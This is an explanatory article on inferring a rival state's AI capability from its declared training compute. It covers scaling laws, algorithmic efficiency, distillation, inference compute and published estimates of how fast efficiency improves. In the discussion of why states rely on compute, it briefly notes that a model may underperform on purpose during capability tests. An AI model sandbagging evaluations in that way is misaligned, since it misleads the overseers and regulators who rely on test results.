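# Declared compute as an upper bound on a rival's AI capability

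## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and why capability is inferred from them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so governments and researchers use it as a rough gauge of what a model can do. This makes it attractive to states that distrust each other, because a state that cannot test a rival's model may still learn its training compute, for instance from a declaration under an agreement, and use that to estimate the model's abilities. The estimate is loose, since developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute and tend to keep their best methods secret. Whether an outsider can turn the estimate into an upper bound, a level the rival cannot have exceeded, depends on what the outsider can safely assume about those secret methods.

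### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP total measures work done, while FLOP per second measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

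In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have passed it. A newsletter piece, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), cites a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (10^27) operations for Astra, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018.

Anyone who knows the hardware can work out such a total by multiplying four numbers:

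C = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Delays in memory and in the network between chips hold it to around 30–50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Its example is an image model from 2020 that took 2,500 days of chip time on chips with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. More recently, Nvidia sustained 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second while training a model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips, according to a Russian-language news item, *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). That figure already accounts for utilisation. A cluster like that would perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine days, but it would need well over a year for a run the size of Grok 4's, so frontier developers use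 far larger clusters.

The other method starts from the model itself. For language models the usual shortcut is

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens × epochs

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, tokens are the word fragments it reads, and epochs are the number of passes it makes through the data. The 6 has a simple origin. Running a token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, costs twice as much again. That makes 2 + 4. Epoch's example is the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models, which read 7.5 billion tokens at 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP each. Multiplying by three for the backward pass gives about 7 × 10^18. The shortcut applied to the model's 213 million parameters would give 9.6 × 10^18, roughly 40% too much, because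 some of the parameters sit in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic. An error of that size hardly matters when the models under comparison differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

Compute estimates are much less accurate when the developer discloses little. Epoch AI grades its estimates by uncertainty, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, and it puts GPT-4 in the widest band because the details came out second-hand. When even second-hand details are missing, Epoch works backwards from a model's test scores to the compute that would normally produce them. A state can't use such a figure to infer capability, because the figure was itself inferred from capability. A truthful declaration by the developer removes these estimation errors.

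Training compute can be counted in different ways. Epoch AI counts only the final run that produced the model, not the experiments that came before it. This can reverse a comparison: GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 once the experiments are included. Heim and Koessler would also leave out post-training, the further rounds of training that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons step by step, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. That ratio dates from 2024, and developers have since relied much more on post-training. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a declaration leaves out some of the compute, the developer will appear to have used its compute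 more efficiently than it did.

### Scaling laws

The link from compute to capability rests on experiments. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. Researchers who trained the same kind of model at many different sizes found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Heim and Koessler trace them through work by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), among others. A common way to write the curve is

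L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−α)

L₀ is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable, and k and α are constants that depend on the methods and the data. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above L₀. Adding a fixed amount of compute therefore reduces the error by less as runs grow, so people in this field think in multiples of compute.

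Loss matters here as an indicator of what a model can do. Lower loss goes with better results on tests of knowledge, coding and the like, but only on average. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and on others scores stay flat for a long stretch as models grow, then appear to jump. Heim and Koessler also point out that scaling laws are patterns in past data and may not hold in the future.

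The smooth curves also depend on methods and data staying the same, because researchers held both fixed in the experiments that produced them. Epoch finds that compute predicts scores when a developer scales up one family of models. The correlation is looser across families with different designs and data. This condition matters most to a state watching a rival, because the rival's models always belong to a different family from its own.

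### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The standard way to handle differences in method is to convert them into compute. Pick a reference set of methods. Suppose those methods need C_ref operations to reach some level of capability, and a particular developer reaches the same level with C_dev. The developer's algorithmic efficiency is the ratio

A = C_ref / C_dev

and its effective compute is

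E = C × A

where C is the compute it actually used. Effective compute is thus the size of run that someone with the reference methods would have needed to match the model. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, as Epoch AI notes in a newsletter post on the subject, because much of the gain may come from better data: cleaner text, better mixtures, examples written for the purpose by people or by other models. All of that goes into A.

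The usual graph plots capability against compute, with each step along the compute axis marking a tenfold increase. One set of methods traces a rising line. Better methods shift the line left by a distance A, so the developer can reach the old capability with less compute or get more capability from the same compute. For example, Epoch reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than the older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both used the same amount of training compute.

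Suppose two developers, P and Q, each truthfully declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP. P uses the reference methods, so its A is 1 and its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP. Q needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, so its A is 10 and its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP. P would need a run ten times as large to match Q's model, but an outsider who has only the two declarations can't see this difference. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, against $7 million for 10^25, so Q's methods save it about $63 million on a single model.

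Gaps like this seem to exist between real companies, though they are hard to measure from outside. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements the other laboratories had. This is unconfirmed, and general impressions of quality are imprecise, but the result is what one would expect if A varied between companies.

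The sideways shift is a simplification, as Epoch acknowledges, because the lines need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study Epoch discusses, compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So A can depend on the size of the run, and the formula should strictly be E = C × A(C). This matters for bounding a rival's capability because outsiders can afford only small experiments. The runs in that study stopped at 10^18 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude below the frontier. An advantage that looks modest at that scale may be much larger at the frontier, or it may be smaller, and nobody has published an experiment that would show which.

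Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, complicates the definition in another way. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its larger teacher with about 3% of the compute, which counts as an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to make models of roughly that quality that need less compute, but cannot use it to make a much better model with another 10^25 FLOP. A high A achieved by distillation is therefore poor evidence that a rival has moved past the frontier, unless the rival had a stronger teacher to copy from.

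Algorithmic efficiency, A, always refers to a particular measure of performance. A developer may be ten times as efficient on coding tests and only twice as efficient on loss, so the value of A depends on which measure is chosen. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets aside some changes as not really quantifiable in terms of efficiency, such as training on human feedback and the ability to handle images as well as text. A text-only model, for example, does not learn to read photographs however much compute its developer uses to train it. Effective compute works best for comparing models that do broadly the same things.

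### Why a state would look at compute at all

The case for inferring capability from compute is mostly practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and finished models as easy to copy and hard to see, whereas large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A handful of companies also dominate key steps in making those chips. The paper discusses several policy tools, including the one at issue here, which is using public information about compute to estimate how capable an actor's AI is now and will be in future.

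Training compute is also a single number, and developers can estimate it before training starts because they plan large runs carefully, given the expense. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists. A third party can check the total without learning the developer's secrets. For example, a cloud company can confirm how many chips ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer with given methods who cuts compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can deliberately train a model to score low on a test.

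Direct testing would reveal more about a rival's AI capability than declared compute does, but a rival with a strong model has obvious reasons to refuse it. Even with full access, testers have trouble proving that a capability is absent, and a model or its maker may underperform on purpose. Effective compute would also be a better guide than the raw count, but calculating it requires knowing algorithmic efficiency (A), which the rival is hiding.

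Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, including capability tests. Domestic regulators can work this way, and the European Union's AI Act, which starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, broadly does. Rival states may never test each other's models. They then rely on the compute figure much more than Heim and Koessler intended, and a margin of error that is tolerable in a first filter becomes a serious problem when the figure is used as the final measure of capability.

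One more problem is real but separate: the rival may lie, or hide a second run in another data centre. Suppose from here on that it does neither, and that the declared figure is a true and complete count for the model in question. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log E = log C + log A

and with C exact, every bit of error in the estimate of E comes from A. An outsider who is wrong about the rival's efficiency by a factor of ten is wrong about its effective compute by a factor of ten, however careful the count.

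## Central estimate, high estimate and ceiling: the argument step by step

An outsider can state its estimate of a rival's effective compute in three ways. A central estimate is the median, which the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. A high estimate is a value that the true figure has only a small, stated chance of exceeding, such as 10% or 1%. A ceiling is a value that the true figure cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold.

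Suppose a rival declares 10^26 FLOP, and the outsider measures the rival's efficiency relative to its own, so A = 1 means the two are equally efficient. The outsider puts the median of A at 4 and the chance that A is above 20 at 10% (both figures are invented). Its central estimate of effective compute is then 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and its high estimate at the 10% level is 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If its uncertainty about A follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption for quantities that vary by multiples, its estimates also imply a 1% chance that A is above about 74 and a 0.1% chance that A is above about 190.

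The outsider could keep choosing smaller probabilities and getting higher estimates, but none of them would be a ceiling, because a bell curve has no upper limit. A ceiling requires a different kind of claim, for example that no existing method beats the outsider's own by more than a factor of 100, which would put the ceiling at 10^28 FLOP. But the bell curve gave a probability of about 0.5% to values of A above 100, so the outsider can't consistently hold both views.

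If the outsider is slightly wrong about the odds, its high estimate is slightly wrong, but if the claim about a factor of 100 is false, the rival might be above the ceiling, and the ceiling doesn't help the outsider judge by how much.

### The argument

The argument for a ceiling has four premises:

1. A model's capability K rises with its effective compute E, or at least never falls as E rises, so K = f(E) for some curve f.
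2. Effective compute is declared compute times efficiency, E = C × A.
3. The outsider knows C.
4. The outsider does not know A, but knows that it is no greater than some value A_max.

It follows that

K ≤ f(C × A_max)

Without the claim that A has a known maximum, the declaration alone sets no ceiling on the rival's capability, however small C is. The rival has reached a capability level that requires effective compute E* if its A equals E*/C, and the remaining premises don't rule out that value. A small C does make high capability less likely, because the rival would need a larger and rarer advantage. This is a good reason to use declared compute for central and high estimates.

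Heim and Koessler's point that compute is hard to manipulate also depends on A being fixed, since it holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets two conditions for a training limit to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and models trainable below the limit must not be dangerous. In the notation here, the second condition is that the limit multiplied by A_max stays below the capability line. Barnett's proposed regime also restricts research into better methods, which makes sense because A_max would otherwise keep growing.

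C × A_max may be far larger than the effective compute of any model that outsiders have seen, in which case nobody has measured the curve f at that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, admits a similar problem with its own proposed limits. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an AI with any particular dangerous ability. Negotiators can avoid f by writing the capability line directly in units of effective compute, but they still have to decide where to draw it.

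### Two rivals with the same declaration

Two hypothetical rivals, X and Y, released identical models last year. They have published the same papers and own the same number of chips. This year each truthfully declares a run of 10^26 FLOP for a model it will keep to itself. X used the methods behind its released model, so its A is 1. Y used a secret new method worth a factor of 30, so its A is 30 and its effective compute is 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

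An outsider can only base an estimate on the declaration, the released models, the papers and the general state of the field. These are the same for X and Y, so any calculation gives the same answer for both. Better statistics or more data about other developers won't help tell them apart.

The outsider has to pick one number for both X and Y. A central estimate of A = 4 overstates X by a factor of 4 and understates Y by a factor of 7.5. A figure that covers both has to be at least 3 × 10^27, which overstates X by a factor of 30. The outsider would apply that figure to X only because X might be Y. X is already honest about its compute, so to lower the figure it would have to show that it has no secret method, and it has nothing it could present to prove that.

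The factor of 30 from Y's method equals about two years of growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which has grown about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Y could also use the method to match X's model with a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and would then truthfully declare a run that looks harmless.

Y's advantage may become visible when it releases the new model, but Y decides when, or whether, to release it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that leading companies will reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. A state would have stronger reasons to withhold its best models.

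### Compute that a truthful total can leave out

A true declaration does not guarantee that C is known. A developer can count truthfully and still leave out compute that contributed to the model's abilities indirectly, because it was first used for something else.

Distillation is the best-known case. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say its development relied heavily on distillation from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and that the reported figure left out the cost of R1. A related practice is to train on text generated by another model. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme example: generating its synthetic data took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.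 OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data, so even a count that includes the generation step leaves out the compute used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI notes that compute rules also tend to miss reward models, which are separate models that grade a model's answers during training.

Call the omitted compute H, and let A′ be the developer's efficiency when everything is counted. Then

E = (C + H) × A′

and an outsider who sees only C will attribute to the rival an efficiency of

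A = A′ × (1 + H/C)

This treats every omitted operation as fully useful, which usually overstates how much those operations contribute, since a student model rarely absorbs everything its teacher can do. The formula still shows that the problem is worst for a small run built on somebody else's large one. H/C is usually modest for a very large run but can be enormous for a small run of this kind, and then a value of A_max that was safe for large runs is useless.

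The simple formula can set the ceiling too low when a rival reuses weights, the trained parameters of an existing model. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, whose training compute MIRI puts at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a rival does so, trains the model further with 10^23 FLOP and declares only that. With A_max = 30, the simple formula gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the compute used to train the original model. The outsider should instead multiply the combined compute by A_max, which gives (5 × 10^24 + 10^23) × 30, or about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying only the new compute would still set the ceiling too low, because a small amount of further training can raise the value of all the earlier training.

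Counting rules can close part of this gap. Casper and colleagues propose that developers count teacher models, purchased services and discarded attempts. They would leave out open resources obtained for free, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. But they suggest counting weights that the same developer released within about the last six months, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the European Union's guidelines on the AI Act count the original model's compute when a developer distils a smaller model from it. Two truthful declarations for the same model can therefore differ several-fold depending on the rule, so an outsider has to know which rule the rival followed.

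If the rival declares all its runs, the outsider can also treat a teacher and its students as one family and judge the family by its largest run. This fails when the teacher belongs to another developer. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of perhaps several, on evidence it calls patchy. But students can fall short of their teacher. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller open models, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 71.5% for R1 to 62.1% for the largest student and 33.8% for the smallest. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, which is some reassurance to a state worried about being overtaken, but much less to one worried about a rival reaching a fixed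 capability level that leading models have already passed.

### Capability added when the model runs

The premise that capability depends on effective compute alone has also weakened. Since late 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model can do better on a hard question if it uses more compute while answering, known as inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did better on a difficult mathematics test with either more reasoning training or more inference compute per question.

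The gains can be large. GPT-4o scored 48% on the hardest part of GPQA, and o1 in its high setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the comparison mixes the effects of training and longer thinking, so it doesn't show how much inference contributes by itself. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner case, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

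Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and Goemans and colleagues say that inference can replace training compute only within limits. Barnett adds that if dangerous abilities need a great deal of inference, a rival may be able to reach them only on large clusters that are already monitored.

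Tools and private data also raise capability without a large training run. Goemans and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. The gain is presumably confined to the tasks the data covers, but those could be the tasks a rival state cares about, and states hold data that no company has, such as classified weapons research. Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and want developers to ask what an actor could get out of the model with given resources and time.

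An outsider can make the same change to the formula by fixing an inference budget and a set of tools and defining K as what the rival's model can do with them. The ceiling then holds only for that budget. For a larger budget, the outsider needs a second maximum for the gain from inference, which it can at least begin to estimate by giving its own models larger inference budgets.

### What released models reveal

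Treating A as completely unknown, as we have so far, is too pessimistic. If a rival has released a model and truthfully declared its compute, an outsider can test the model, work out how much compute the reference methods would need to match it, and divide that by the declared compute. The result is the rival's A when it trained that model. Developers seldom forget the methods they have used, so this is a minimum for the rival's present efficiency.

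Evidence from a released model can show that a rival is, for example, at least five times as efficient as the reference, but it can't set an upper limit on the rival's efficiency, because the rival may have held back its best methods or found them later. Outsiders can still use the evidence to update the central estimate, which may be the most useful thing they can do with a released model.

Even the minimum is less reliable if the two models differ greatly in size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the possibility that efficiency improves faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Epoch AI notes that, in the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, extending the fitted lines to 10^23 FLOP turns the measured 26-fold advantage into one of more than 20,000-fold. Epoch AI rightly regards this as a heroic extrapolation, but an outsider who has tested only a rival's small models has to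 rely on something similar to say anything about its large ones.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The two-rivals story is invented, but OpenAI's models resemble it in one respect. GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat GPT-4.5, released that February, on many useful tasks such as coding and search, although its final training run was very likely smaller, as Epoch AI judged in September 2025. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

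Epoch AI's explanation is that new reasoning methods made post-training so much more productive that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training (the main training run). In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI lacked the time, and the compute for experiments, to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

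An outsider who held truthful declarations for both models and assumed equal efficiency would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. The scaling laws apparently still held. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, too short a period for methods to change much. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, landed on or above that trend. More compute with the same methods still produced more capability, and GPT-5 moved ahead because it had a higher A. A ceiling with an A_max well above 10 would still have held, although Epoch AI warns that its tenfold figure is rough and depends on the test.

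The case is weaker evidence for hidden leads than it first seems, because the method was no longer secret by August 2025. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024, and several competitors had since built reasoning models. Anyone tracking the field would have raised the estimate of A before GPT-5 appeared. Rival Y more closely resembles OpenAI in the summer of 2024, when it had the method but outsiders had not yet seen the results. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the nearly 10^27 operations reported for GPT-6 Astra fit that forecast.

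### Four meanings of "worst case"

A negotiator who asks what a declared run of 10^26 FLOP could amount to "in the worst case" may get answers that differ by many orders of magnitude, because people mean different things by the phrase.

The ceiling can mean the physical limit, the most that any algorithm could get out of 10^26 operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models are very roughly 100,000 times less efficient at learning than humans, and that the ultimate limit is far beyond the human brain. On those figures, the ceiling for 10^26 FLOP is above 10^31 FLOP at current algorithmic efficiency. Judged by that ceiling, no treaty that allowed useful training runs could keep capability below a set line.

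Others use "ceiling" to mean the largest gain anyone has observed, but that figure depends heavily on noise. One common method measures how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls from model to model. Applied to only a handful of models, it has produced rates as high as 30,000-fold a year, which Epoch AI dismisses as a dubious outlier. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, and naively compounding that over twelve months gives a rate of about 240 millionfold. Each new noisy dataset or method may raise the record, so it isn't a ceiling.

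The high estimate, unlike the other three, openly allows for being wrong. If a state uses estimates with a 10% chance of being exceeded for twenty unrelated declarations, it should expect the truth to exceed about two of them. If one rival made all twenty declarations, the errors would occur together, because a secret method that improves one of its models will probably improve the rest. Policy proposals sometimes rest on high estimates without giving the probability. MIRI proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and calls this "taking a gamble" that a run of that size could not produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. It argues for a limit far below today's frontier because the odds are so unclear.

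Finally, "worst case" can mean the largest A consistent with the outsider's evidence, however unlikely that value is. Everything the outsider has seen of X and Y fits A = 1, A = 30 and A = 3,000 equally well. To rule out 3,000, the outsider needs a claim about the traces such an advantage would leave, for instance that the rival's staff could not have kept so valuable a method secret for two years. If the claim is sound, the outsider has a ceiling, with the claim among its stated assumptions. Without such a claim, the largest consistent A is the physical limit again.

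## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and how uncertain the rate is

An outsider who tests a rival's released model can work out how efficient the rival was when it trained that model, but the rival's methods will have improved since. To update the figure, the outsider needs to know the factor by which algorithmic efficiency (A) grows each year. If A was 2 two years ago, it is now 18 at 3× a year, or 200 at 10× a year.

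Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains for language models range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. Noisy data explain part of that spread. The rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things and measure them at very different scales.

### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method, which produced the 30,000-fold outlier, tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a fixed level of performance. It plots the compute of each model that sets a new low, on a logarithmic scale, against the model's release date. The slope of a line through the points gives the rate. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown used a fixed target of this kind for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

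In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimates of algorithmic progress based on the compute needed to reach a fixed score vary about tenfold with the benchmark and score chosen. Early developers could reach an easy target just by adding compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. Reaching a hard target might have taken them an impractical amount of compute, in which case better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

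The alternative is to fit one equation for compute, capability and time to many models at once. Ho et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with more than 200 test results on two standard text collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank, from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law and assumed that developers get more out of every parameter and every token each year, by a constant percentage. With a single term for compute in place of their separate terms for parameters and data, the equation is

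L(C, t) = L₀ + k × (C × e^(gt))^(−α)

where t is the number of years since the start of the data and e^g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Their central estimate was about 3× a year, so the compute needed for a given loss halved roughly every eight months. Over the whole period that adds up to a factor of about 22,000.

Fitting all the models together averages over performance levels, so it doesn't require choosing a target. But it needs a lot of good data and assumes a particular shape for the scaling law, two weaknesses discussed in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). The 3× figure is also out of date, because it covers only pre-training and its data stop before the first reasoning models.

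### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that leading developers get from better methods at a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, since this requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with something that never happened, such as a training run at today's scale with 2020 methods. Researchers approximate such runs by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

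A follower catching up probably improves faster than the leader, because it can use distillation and knows from the start that the goal is reachable. The catch-up rate would therefore probably exaggerate the danger for a state that fears being overtaken.

### Estimates for recent models

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, returned to the question in December 2025 with other co-authors. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* they placed 179 models on a single capability scale, built from scores on 38 benchmarks. For the models with known training compute they then used the equation

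K = s × ln C + b

where s is the capability gained per unit of log compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can cut ln C by Δb/s and keep the same K. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(Δb/s).

The team estimated s from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by s gives 1.77, so algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6×, a year. Among the models with the best methods at each date, the rate was about 9× a year.

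The main weakness of the estimate is s, which is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in s cause large errors in the rate. The Llama 2 family gives s = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives s = 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year. The team trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to drop it.

They also estimated s from all the models at once, which gave 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. This estimate probably attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×. The two intervals do not overlap, although both come from the same project and largely the same data. Each reflects the scatter of the data under one method, but not the uncertainty about which method is right. An outsider who based a high estimate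 on either interval would therefore be overconfident.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability fell from 2023 to 2025. He used compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line through the lowest-compute models at each five-point step on the index. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average using weights he chose by judgement was about 60×. Both figures are for catch-up and include gains from post-training, so they ought to be higher than Ho et al.'s 3×. Scher forecast 20× for the following year.

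Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that a few wasteful models drove the result. He named Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with a lot of extra compute. If the first model to reach a level is wasteful, the next one looks like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong.

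He still thought the method unreliable, because its rates ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year across capability levels. He also thought it overstated catch-up, partly because newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. But he agreed that 3× was too low. The two men made similar forecasts of the compute needed, a year later, to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025. Shah's central guess implied a 13-fold fall and Scher's a 20-fold fall.

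In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed this work and gave a best guess of about 10× a year for all training, including post-training, though he joked about how rough the number was. He argued that the rate is at least several times a year because different methods all point that way, as does a comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which implies 2× to 5× a year. He also listed an estimate of 3× that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got from a statistical model.

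| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho et al. | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, on updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, line method | Mostly pre-training, fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (range of results) |
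| MIRI (Scher's forecast) | Catch-up, including post-training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Post-training is the least understood part. Developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it, so nobody can fit a trend. Ho cites a figure of 3× a year from Anthropic's safety policy, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning.

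### Developers differ at any one date

Ho et al. assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had the same methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimated rate in either direction, because developers know how good their methods are when they decide how large a run to make. If those with better methods tend to choose smaller runs, because they can already beat their competitors, small runs in the data do surprisingly well and compute looks less useful than it is. The estimate then attributes too much of the improvement over time to better methods, so the rate is too high. If developers with better methods choose larger runs, the rate is too low.

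Whitfill simulated how a correlation between good methods and large datasets would change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, using Ho et al.'s dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 cut the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. He warns that these numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that selection bias inflates the estimated growth rate. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, the exponent that links loss to the amount of data is about 0.37. Ho et al. got about 0.04 from their historical data. If selection explains the whole difference, they overstated the growth exponent g ninefold, and 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho et al. attribute the difference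 to the scale of the models in their data, though Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating for his own paper.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 seem to fit the pattern that makes estimates too high, since OpenAI apparently had the better methods and chose the smaller run. Scher avoided this problem by comparing two models from one developer, Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run, so part of its gain comes from inference compute.

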